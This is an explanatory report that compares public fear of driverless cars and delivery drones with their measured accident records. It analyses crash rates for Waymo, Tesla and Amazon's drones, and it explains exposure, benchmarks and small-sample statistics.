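# Public fear of autonomous machines compared with their measured risks

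## What counts as fear and what counts as risk

An autonomous machine is a vehicle or aircraft that does its task without a person steering it, though people may supervise from a distance. Two kinds now operate among the public in some places. A driverless car runs on public roads with no human driver. A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that flies parcels to customers largely under automatic control. Both have met resistance, and people who find this puzzling usually point to accident figures.

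The contrast between fear and measured risk is plainest for driverless cars. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable riding in one (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). Five months later, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reported that cars operated by Waymo, the largest operator, had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities (IIHS, 2026, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

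Pew asked about comfort in driverless cars generally, while IIHS counted the collisions of one company's fleet. The difference between their numbers therefore doesn't measure irrational fear. Someone could accept the crash figure in full and still tell Pew they were uncomfortable.

Cars with driver assistance are a separate category. Systems such as General Motors' Super Cruise can steer and control speed, but a human driver must always stay alert and ready to take over. Engineers call this Level 2 automation. Waymo's cars are Level 4, meaning that under certain conditions they do all the driving without human supervision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, notes in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies filing crash reports have sometimes reported one kind of system as the other.

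### Hazard, exposure and measured risk

A hazard is anything with the potential to do harm. A car moving at 30 miles per hour is a hazard whether a person or a machine is driving it, and so is a parcel hanging over a pavement. Risk also includes the probability that the harm happens. The National Academies' *Understanding Hazards and Risks* illustrates the difference with hurricanes. A region that has a severe hurricane every 200 years faces the same hazard as a region that has one every 20 years, but a tenth of the risk.

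Measured risk is the harm in the accident records divided by exposure, the amount of activity that produced those accidents, measured in miles, flights, flight hours or deliveries. (Risk analysts also use "exposure" for being subject to a danger, as a worker is exposed to asbestos.) Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, give a typical measure of this type, the expected number of deaths per 100 million hours of exposure. They also warn that no such measure is the risk itself. Risk concerns what may happen in future activity, which can differ a good deal from the past record when a machine's software and territory keep changing.

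Crash counts must be divided by miles driven to compare the risks of different fleets. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one robotaxi company reports 40 crashes in a year over 20 million miles, and its rival reports 10 over 2 million miles. The first company had four times as many crashes but the better safety record, with 2 crashes per million miles compared with the rival's 5. If the rival didn't publish its mileage, nobody outside the company could tell which was safer.

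In the United States, companies must report crashes to NHTSA, but not how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, and NHTSA cautions that its published counts are not adjusted for exposure. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the paper behind the IIHS announcement, could therefore convert 64 Waymo crashes and 900,509 crashes by human drivers, totals that can't be meaningfully compared, into rates of 1.28 and 4.06 per million miles. It could not do the same for any other operator.

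The choice of unit can change which aircraft operator appears safer. Two hypothetical drone companies might each have 10 accidents, one over 100,000 flights of 10 miles and the other over 200,000 flights of 2 miles. The short-haul company has half the accident rate per flight but two and a half times the rate per mile, with 25 accidents per million miles against 10. Both calculations are correct, and a customer who wants a parcel delivered would reasonably look at the rate per delivery.

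A resident under the flight path also cares how many flights pass overhead. OPSS, the British product-safety regulator, lists "the risk per unit of exposure" and the population's level of exposure as separate items in its definition of risk analysis. If a company goes from 5 flights a day over a street to 200, with the same accident rate per flight, the risk to people in that street rises fortyfold. A resident would then be right to say the skies have become more dangerous, even though the company's safety record has not changed.

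### Four things that go by the name of fear

Perceived risk is how dangerous people judge something to be, regardless of its accident record. Acceptance is willingness to use a machine or to let it operate nearby. It depends on perceived risk and on concerns about price, noise, privacy and jobs.

"Public fear" can mean at least four different reactions: an estimate of danger, a feeling of unease, refusal to use the machine, and opposition to its presence nearby. These often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

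Suppose a woman has read the Waymo figures, believes them, and thinks the car is less likely to crash than she is. She rides in it because it is the quickest way home, and she would vote against banning it, but her stomach tightens every time the steering wheel turns by itself. Unease is the only item on the list that applies to her. A taxi driver in the same city might be her opposite. He expects driverless cars to crash less than his colleagues do, would feel quite calm in one, and might take one to the airport, but he wants the city to ban them because they will put him out of work. A third person never books a ride because she likes to drive, so her refusal doesn't show how dangerous she thinks the car is.

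*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) reviewed evidence that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their own assessment of it, and that when the two conflict, the emotion often drives behavior. In the paper's example, many people strongly fear plane crashes, which they know are very unlikely, but have little fear of car accidents, which are more likely. If people react to driverless cars the same way, better accident figures could change what they believe without changing how they feel or what they do.

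Pew Research Center's *Americans cautious about the deployment of driverless cars* reports an older survey, from November 2021, that asked the same respondents several of these questions. Only 27% expected widespread use of the cars to increase traffic deaths and injuries, while 39% expected a decrease. But 63% would not want to ride in one, 45% would not be comfortable sharing the road with them, and 44% called their widespread use a bad idea for society. Even if everyone who expected more casualties also refused to ride, at least 36% of adults would not want to ride but did not predict a rise. The survey is five years old, and expecting more casualties nationally isn't quite the same as expecting harm on one's own next trip. Still, the figures show that people don't stay away only because they think the cars will kill more people.

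### When a reaction is out of proportion

Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents American state road-safety offices, complained of a double standard in response to the IIHS study. In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, he said that Americans have expected these vehicles to be flawless while quietly accepting the human driving record. He may be right, but showing this would require a reliable crash rate for the vehicles, a fair comparison with human drivers, and evidence that accidents are what people object to.

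A reliable rate of harm requires a published exposure figure, such as the number of flights, and enough exposure for the harm in question, with rarer harms requiring more. Suppose a drone company completes 10,000 delivery flights and injures nobody. Its measured injury rate is zero, but if the true rate were 3 injuries per 10,000 flights, the company would still have about a 5% chance of injuring nobody, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 is roughly 0.05. The record is therefore decent evidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000, but very little evidence that it is far below that. Ten million flights without an injury would lower that upper limit to 3 in 10 million.

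A low rate of minor crashes also does not establish a low rate of fatal ones. In *RAVE Checklist*, a set of fifteen recommendations for studies of this kind, Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024) advise caution in applying findings from minor crashes to severe ones, because the causes may differ. The working group included people from universities, insurers and operators, and the lead author works at Waymo. A crash rate also applies only to the fleet it was measured on, so Waymo's rate does not show how safe a competitor's cars or a drone would be.

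A fair comparison of driverless cars with human drivers has to correct for errors in both directions. Human drivers leave around half of their crashes unreported, while until a rule change in 2025, operators of driverless cars had to report incidents as slight as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. Comparing raw reports would therefore make driverless cars look much worse than they are. But driverless cars often travel empty, with no occupant to injure, so their injuries per mile can be lower than the human figure even if they drive no better. Road type also matters. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, so the researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data.

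Comparisons with human drivers also depend on which drivers are included. The usual benchmark is the crash rate of all drivers in the same places, including the drunk, the distracted and the aggressive. That is a sensible standard for a city deciding whether to let the cars in, but a careful, sober driver deciding whether to ride in one instead of driving might want a tougher one. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate subjects for research, and they add that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

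The risks of delivery drones can be compared with those of several alternatives: a van, a bicycle courier, or the customer driving to the shop. The National Academies note that people always choose between options, each with some risks and some benefits, and never between risks alone.

Some objections to autonomous machines concern harms other than accidents. In the 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 83% of adults expected driverless cars to put many people who drive for a living out of work. Even a very low crash rate would not address that concern. Drones raise concerns about privacy. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey-takers' use of AI, asked respondents to imagine a delivery drone recording them through their bedroom window and say how comfortable they would be. Someone who answers "not at all" is objecting to the recording, and would presumably object just as much if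 the drone never crashed.

Some objections are hard to classify. In the same Pew survey, 76% expected that the cars' computers would be easy to hack in ways that put safety at risk. This is a fear about safety, but an accident record can't include an attack that hasn't happened yet, so a low crash rate to date is at best weak evidence against it.

The four reactions also differ in how they can be wrong. An estimate of danger can be too high or too low compared with a measured rate, but unease has no units that would allow such a comparison. How reasonable a refusal is depends partly on what the person gives up, and someone with a car available gives up almost nothing by declining a robotaxi. Opposition affects other people, so it arguably needs better reasons, but those reasons may include who bears the risk. The National Academies give the example of pesticides, which help feed the population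 but endanger farm workers. Even if the total danger to society has fallen, that may not reassure the workers. A pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car, or a household that never orders by drone, could similarly object to bearing risks from a service they don't use.

Without a rate of harm, there is not enough evidence to call public fear either disproportionate or justified. People who feel at ease with an operator that publishes no mileage also have no measured risk to support their confidence.

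Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the comparison between fear and risk. Accident records can yield a rate when exposure figures exist. Without those figures, researchers can still study what kinds of crashes occur, as Jang (2026) did in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* with 2,450 incidents from all the operators that report to NHTSA, but such work cannot show who crashes more often. Surveys measure how common each reaction is, provided that their questions distinguish one reaction from another. Research on risk perception looks for the traits that make one hazard more frightening than another with a similar toll. Experiments can test causes by changing a single detail of a story and seeing whether people's answers change, but the choices are usually hypothetical. Studies of opinion before and after an accident or an announcement deal with real events, but they do not control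 what else happened that week. Disputes in towns and regulators' offices show what people objected to when something was at stake, and whether accidents were the reason.

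## The crash record of driverless cars

Most of the evidence on the safety of driverless cars comes from Waymo's fleet, because only Waymo publishes full mileage figures. Researchers have measured its crash rate in two main ways. IIHS read the federal crash reports and judged which crashes were serious enough to compare with police records. Waymo's researchers avoided most of that judgement by counting only crashes that injured somebody or set off an airbag. Both methods put Waymo's crash rate far below that of human drivers, though the size of the gap depends on the assumptions.

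### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

For the IIHS study, Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. Companies often sent several updates on one crash, and General Motors, which owned the robotaxi company Cruise, filed a second copy of every Cruise report. Without these repeats, there were 977 incidents. The researchers excluded incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving the car, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on a car. They also excluded two whose narratives were too incomplete to judge, which left 736.

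Human drivers report far fewer of their minor crashes than robotaxi companies do, so the three researchers read each narrative and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They counted any crash that set off an airbag, but usually not one in which somebody complained of pain but then left the scene. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which made up 22% of the 736. Waymo's cars had 89 of these 159 crashes, 64 of them with no human driver in the car.

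The result depends heavily on which crashes the researchers judged a person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, over about 50 million miles. Counting all 372 gives 7.4 crashes per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06. Counting only the 25 that the researchers were confident a person would have reported gives 0.5, which is 88% below the human rate. The published figure of 68% below counts both the "yes" and "maybe" crashes.

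The researchers checked their coding by looking for signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. They take this as a sign that they counted too many crashes rather than too few. That seems a little generous, because the 16% amounts to about 92 crashes they left out. Including those, about 180 crashes had some police involvement, more than the 159 they kept. But police may turn up at a robotaxi incident without filing a crash report, and raising Waymo's count in the same proportion would shrink the gap only from 68% to 64%.

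For human drivers, Teoh and colleagues used police-reported crashes from the same urban areas and years, over 222 billion miles of driving, and excluded freeways.

| City | Driverless Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's rate compared with humans' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
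| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin result is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of slightly higher, so the figure is almost no evidence of how Waymo drives in Austin. The total for all cities is much more certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75% lower than the human rate. Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix, where humans crash often, but the reduction is still 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's mix of cities.

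For crashes that injured somebody, the reduction was 81%. Waymo had 14 of these, plus 7 for which nobody recorded whether anyone was hurt or how badly. If all 7 caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%. Part of the reduction comes from empty cars, which made up 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the study's crashes. Crashes with an empty Waymo car caused only property damage 81% of the time, compared with 55% when the car had passengers.

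Some kinds of crash were too rare to compare. Three of Waymo's crashes involved a cyclist, a rate 19% above that of human drivers, but the confidence interval runs from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. The evidence is clearer for running into the car in front, which Waymo's cars did twice in 50 million miles, 91% less often than human drivers.

### Waymo's figures and the human benchmark

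Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers on a regularly updated web page, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles, more than five times as many as the IIHS study. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. That works out to about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and 3 serious crashes where they would have had 58. In Austin, where Waymo has now driven 21 million miles, injury crashes were 84% below the human benchmark. Across all five cities, crashes that injured cyclists were 86% below it.

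*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, applied the same method to 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. The largest reduction was at intersections, where injury crashes with another vehicle were 96% less frequent than in the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%), according to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*. In Phoenix, however, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars slightly more often than the benchmark predicted.

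To build a human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate, and keep only passenger vehicles on the types of road the cars use. They count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company's fleet is like one of those drivers, so comparing its crash rate with the overall rate of one crash per 200 miles would make it look twice as bad as an identical human driver. The national rates are 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

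Waymo also corrects the human injury-crash rate for crashes that never reach the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the reported rate by 0.68, which raises it by almost half. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks this way, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

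Finally, the researchers weight the benchmark toward the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crash rates are higher in dense areas. This is reasonable, since cars that drive mostly in dense traffic should be compared with human drivers in dense traffic, but it has a large effect in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban area, including Oakland, and found 1.27, or about 1.9 after the same correction for unreported crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the two benchmarks agree almost exactly once both include that correction. With the lower San Francisco figure, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes falls from 82% to about 71%.

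The 95% figure for serious crashes has a different weakness. It is based on only three crashes. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report records a death or an incapacitating injury, and it leaves the case as "unknown" if the report hasn't arrived. *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?* (Reyes, 2026), a Texas law firm's review of federal reports, lists four Waymo incidents marked as serious with hospitalization between June 2025 and July 2026 alone. In some of these, a human may have been driving the Waymo, or the injuries may not have met the police definition. Adding all four would still leave a reduction of about 88%.

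Waymo also advertises its cars as "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver." Axios quotes this claim but notes that the industry has no common yardstick. The tenfold figure does not closely match Waymo's own data or IIHS's. By Waymo's figures, its cars have about one-twentieth of the human rate of serious crashes and between a fifth and a sixth of the human rate of injury crashes. IIHS's broader count puts their crash rate at about a third of the human rate.

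Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Waymo cites a study of 25 million driverless miles that it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re. The cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven vehicles. Compared only with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Because Waymo was a partner in this study too, the findings are not independent of the company.

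### Too few deaths to count

For deaths the evidence is much thinner. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, drivers covering Waymo's 271 million miles would have had about six. (The national death rate, recently a little over one per 100 million miles, would give about three, but it counts people killed and not vehicles involved, and it includes freeways and country roads.)

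Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a record with no events in it. If a fleet has no fatal crashes in n miles, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. The reasoning is the same as for the 10,000 injury-free drone flights described earlier. When crashes happen independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−rn), which drops to 5% when rn is about 3.

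A fleet needs to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate is lower than the human rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles. If Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a fatal crash, it could have put an upper limit of 1.1 per 100 million miles on its rate, half the human figure.

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026. If their true rate were the same as that of human drivers, with six fatal crashes expected, the chance of two or fewer would be about 6%. That is suggestive, but it just misses the usual 5% standard. If only three were expected, two crashes would be almost no evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it doesn't report them separately.

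A third fatal crash followed in August 2026. None of the three appears to involve a Waymo car driving into somebody through its own error, though much of the detail comes from the company and investigators have not made final findings in every case.

- In San Francisco, in January 2025, an empty Waymo was among several vehicles in a fatal pile-up. NBC Bay Area reported that another vehicle had hit it from behind. According to Humanoid Liability, a site that tracks such incidents, it was waiting at a red light when a speeding Tesla struck it, and police arrested the Tesla's driver.
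- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. Reyes points out that police sought a hit-and-run charge against the second driver, but that this doesn't explain the first impact.
- In Dallas, in August 2026, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo. According to Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, the Waymo had already slowed to about 5 mph, and police said nobody was at fault.

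Crashes in which Waymo's cars seem blameless belong in its total, because the human figure of 4,895 also includes drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light. A comparison has to use either involvement or fault for both groups, and nobody has a reliable count of fault for all human drivers.

The available evidence on fault favors Waymo. Teoh and colleagues judged its car to be the main contributor, or possibly the main contributor, in 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes from a later period. The one most clearly attributable to Waymo was a mechanical failure in Austin, where a front wheel came off. Still, the cars sometimes hit people even when no other vehicle has pushed anyone into them. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a January 2026 crash, described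 in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), in which an empty Waymo struck a 9-year-old crossing a street in a Santa Monica school zone, causing minor injuries.

### Objections to the Waymo record

A common objection is that Waymo's cars drive in easier conditions, in limited areas of cities with little snow. Excluding freeways and weighting by neighborhood corrects for much of this difference, but not all. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and no mileage data exist to correct for speed limits. Time of day may bias the comparison against Waymo, because crash rates are higher late at night. In the study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which suggests that its cars do more than their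 share of night driving.

These corrections can't show how the cars would do in a Minnesota winter, and they show little about freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) provides human crash rates on freeways for later comparison with driverless cars, but Waymo says it has too few freeway miles to use them. The company suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere in November 2026, after California barred them.

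Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026) that Waymo keeps changing its vehicles and software, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo correctly replies that recent miles make up most of the total because its fleet has grown so fast. Understanding AI put the total at 96 million miles in June 2025, so Waymo drove about 65% of its miles in the following year.

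The recent results also look much like the older ones. In an update covering more than 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes than expected. Subtracting those figures from the June totals leaves about 28 injury crashes from April to June, roughly 83% fewer than the approximately 162 expected of human drivers. This estimate is crude because it uses rounded percentages and assumes that Waymo didn't revise its benchmark in between, but there is no sign in it that newer software is worse.

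This answers Reimer's point about the past better than his point about the future. A good record across many software versions is a reason to expect the next one to be good, but a faulty update can affect a whole fleet at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers. Fixes can also fail. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past school buses stopped with their red lights flashing. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked, and said that most of the reported incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix.

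Skeptics can also question the mileage, since both IIHS and Waymo calculate crash rates using miles reported by the company. But a 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had driven less than a third of the miles it reported. The crash reports are harder to distort, because federal rules require them and Waymo publishes a list that lets researchers match its counts to the government's. Teoh and colleagues would still prefer a rule requiring every operator to report its miles by month and location, which seems clearly right.

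Empty cars probably explain little of Waymo's reduction in injuries. An empty car can still injure a pedestrian or the people in another vehicle, and Waymo counts those injuries. Its airbags also go off whether or not anybody is inside, and the reduction in crashes that set off airbags is as large as the reduction in injuries.

The most serious gap in the crash record is that it leaves out failures that don't end in a crash, even though some of them, such as delaying an ambulance, can lead to a death. The AI Incident Database's *Waymo Driver* page lists 13 Waymo cars that reportedly entered closed freeway construction zones between April 11 and May 18, 2026. DeLatte (2026) reported in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion* that a deputy constable had to get into an empty Waymo and drive it out of the way of emergency crews heading to a fatal gas explosion.

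Waymo's crash record over hundreds of millions of miles is decent evidence that its cars' common errors aren't very dangerous. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, such as driving toward a road crew, where one crash might kill several people. Human drivers also block ambulances and pass stopped school buses, but police crash files don't record how often they do so per mile, so nobody can say whether Waymo's cars do it more or less often.

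### Other operators and Tesla

Cruise ended driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The IIHS study included 41 driverless Cruise crashes of the kind a person might have reported. Cruise's cars were the main or possible contributor in 22% of them, compared with 16% for Waymo. These percentages don't show how often the cars crashed, and neither Cruise nor Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, published the mileage needed to calculate that.

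Tesla has released just enough information for others to estimate its robotaxis' crash rate. It launched the service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front seat to monitor the car, so the early miles were not driverless in the sense used here. Electrek, a news site on electric vehicles, read the mileage off a chart in Tesla's earnings report and calculated one crash per 55,000 miles. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one per 57,000. Tesla reports that human drivers of its cars have one minor collision per 229,000 miles. The robotaxis' crash rate would be about four times that, and more than eight times a national figure of one crash per 500,000 miles.

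Neither multiple is reliable. Tesla did not confirm the 800,000 miles, as EVXL's *Tesla's Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) acknowledges. Even for the total through November, Electrek read the company's chart as showing 500,000 miles and Fortune read it as 700,000. The crash count includes minor incidents that a human driver would never report. It also includes some crashes that Tesla probably did not cause, such as a city bus hitting a stationary robotaxi, which EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) mentions. Tesla at first withheld the narratives that would have let outsiders sort these cases but later released them, according to BASENOR's *Tesla Robotaxi Austin Safety Record*, a vendor's blog post.

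The "eight times" figure also seems to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles, as described above. One per 500,000 miles is 2 per million miles, very close to the national crash rate. Using the rate of crashed vehicles, 3.3 per million miles, would reduce the multiple to about five, before any allowance for unreported human crashes.

Tesla's claims in its own favor are no stronger. In July 2026 the company announced that its cars had driven more than 380,000 miles without a monitor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Even if this meant no crashes at all, the rule of three would put the upper limit on their crash rate at about 8 per million miles, twice the human rate in the IIHS study. A crash-free record over that distance therefore could not have shown that Tesla's cars were as safe as human drivers.

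*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by the Tesla critic Brad Munchen, counts 24 driverless crashes in federal reports through September 2026, over nearly 2 million miles. Two of Tesla's crashes since 2025 put someone in hospital, and one of those cars had no monitor in it.

Tesla's rate of 12 crashes per million miles is better compared with Waymo's than with the human rate, because both companies file under the same rules, while most human drivers don't report scrapes. Reyes found 1,200 Waymo crashes in the federal file for the 14 months from June 2025 to July 2026. Waymo drove about 175 million miles in the twelve months to June 2026 alone, so its rate was at most about 7 per million. This suggests Tesla's cars crash more often, but the two companies' cities differ, Tesla's crash count is small, and its mileage is doubtful. If Tesla's July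 total and Munchen's figure are both right, Tesla drove four-fifths of its driverless miles after announcing that total.

Munchen adds that in five of Tesla's 43 robotaxi crashes, an employee was driving the car by remote control at impact. Four of those cars had stopped or couldn't proceed on their own before the employee took over. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox contain no such case. Tesla reported to NHTSA that its automated system was engaged in all five crashes, but they were not driverless under the definition used here.

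## The accident record of delivery drones

There is much less safety data on delivery drones than on Waymo's cars, and most of it comes from reports on individual crashes and rough totals from the companies. The best-documented crashes involve the MK30, the drone that Amazon's Prime Air service uses to carry parcels of up to 5 pounds. It weighs more than 80 pounds, according to DroneDJ's *Amazon drone crash reignites safety, regulation questions*. It can cruise at 73 mph and fly 400 feet above the ground, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*.

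### Amazon's known crashes

Five accidents between October 2025 and November 2026 brought down six of Amazon's drones. No serious injuries were reported.

| Date | Place | What happened | Damage and injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2025 | Tolleson, Arizona | Two drones hit the same crane nine minutes apart | Substantial damage to both drones and a battery fire; official record lists no injuries |
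| November 18, 2025 | Waco, Texas | Drone clipped an internet cable after a delivery | Damage to propellers and cable; no injuries |
| February 4, 2026 | Richardson, Texas | Drone hit an apartment building and fell | Drone broke apart, minimal damage to building; no injuries reported |
| July 29, 2026 | Darlington, England | Drone came down in a garden, after touching an object by Amazon's account | British investigators opened an inquiry; no injuries known |
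| November 20, 2026 | Huntington Woods, Michigan | Drone hit a fiber-optic cable after a delivery, then a garage | Damage to garage roof; no injuries |

The Tolleson crash has the most detailed official account, available on NTSB Reports (2025), a website that republishes the files of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Amazon's ground crews scanned the area from rooftops twice a day for new obstacles, and that morning's scan, at 6:58, found none. Between 7:30 and 8:00, workers put up a mobile crane about a mile and a quarter from the drone base. At 9:49, a drone following its planned route about 200 feet up flew into the crane's boom. The crane operator stopped work and was examining the damage when another drone hit, at 9:58 according to the NTSB Reports (2025) entry for that aircraft. The official record lists no injuries, but Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone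 Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane* cites local reports that one person was treated for smoke inhalation.

Amazon said it was confident "there wasn't an issue with the drones or the technology that supports them," according to Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. The company nonetheless added visual inspections for cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The association's argument seems stronger. Every part on both drones may have worked as designed, but the service was relying on a scan nearly three hours old, neither drone avoided a crane in front of it, and the first crash didn't prevent the second.

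In both the Waco and Huntington Woods crashes, a drone hit an overhead wire just after making a delivery. The Waco drone struck a thin cable, which triggered an automatic emergency landing, according to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025). A year later in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, a drone left a bottle of shampoo in a backyard and rose into a wire directly above it. Kimmins (2026), in *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*, reports that it lost a propeller and hit a neighbor's garage, leaving a gap in the shingles. It became entangled in power lines, according to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notice quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026).

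Amazon was flying far more by the time of the second cable strike, so its rate of such accidents may have fallen, but its drones evidently still had trouble avoiding thin wires. Cable strikes can also injure people. In August 2025, a British police drone flown by an officer hit an overhead cable and seriously injured a child's hand (DroneXL, 2026).

Less is known about the other two accidents. In Richardson, the drone hit the building, broke apart and crashed to the ground, according to AIAA's *Prime Air Drone Falls in Residential Area During Texas Test Operations* (2026). The resident who filmed it said that it landed near a maintenance worker (dronenews.africa, 2026). If so, it was the closest call on the list. Reports disagree about whether there was a fire. The local fire department found none, but the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Amazon AI Delivery Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment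 Building, Causing Property Damage* (2026) mentions a small grass fire.

Amazon says the aircraft that crashed in Darlington was working and touched an object sticking up from below, according to Popa (2026) in *Amazon's drone fleet is expanding sixfold in America*. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) has opened an inquiry.

MK30s have also crashed during tests at Amazon's range in Pendleton, Oregon. These crashes shouldn't count toward a delivery accident rate, because engineers often provoke failures on purpose. Before one collision in February 2025, the team had placed a cart in the delivery area and deliberately flown another drone overhead, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025). But tests can expose faults that a whole fleet shares. Two MK30s crashed in December 2024 during a trial of new software because of wrong altitude readings. In January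 2025, Amazon suspended deliveries until April out of concern that dust was interfering with the drones' altitude sensors.

### Crash rates from incomplete totals

Amazon's crash rate in 2025 is impossible to calculate. FLYING noted in November 2025 that the company had given no update on its deliveries since passing 100 in 2023. Amazon has disclosed a little more in 2026. In November 2026, a spokesperson said its drones were making nearly 6,000 flights per day and had delivered "hundreds of thousands of packages this year."

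"Hundreds of thousands" of deliveries should mean at least 200,000 and less than a million. With three known crashes in 2026, that gives a rough rate of 3 to 15 crashes per million deliveries. The rate would be higher if reporters missed some crashes. Because three is a small number, chance alone could make the true rate as low as a fifth of the calculated one or as high as three times it. At 6,000 flights a day, or about 2.2 million a year, a rate of 3 to 15 per million would mean 7 to 33 crashes a year.

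The injury rate is harder to estimate because nobody is known to have been hurt in 2026. The upper limit on Amazon's injury rate, calculated by the rule of three, is also between 3 and 15 per million deliveries, depending on how many deliveries it actually made.

The number of deliveries is better known at Darlington than at most American sites, because the regulator capped them at 100 a day, on weekdays only. DroneXL (2026) reported that they began in early May, so Amazon can't have made more than about 6,300 before the crash on July 29. That is at least 160 crashes per million deliveries, more than ten times the top of the range for the whole fleet. But one crash is also compatible with a true rate as low as 4 per million, so it isn't good evidence that Darlington is more dangerous than anywhere else.

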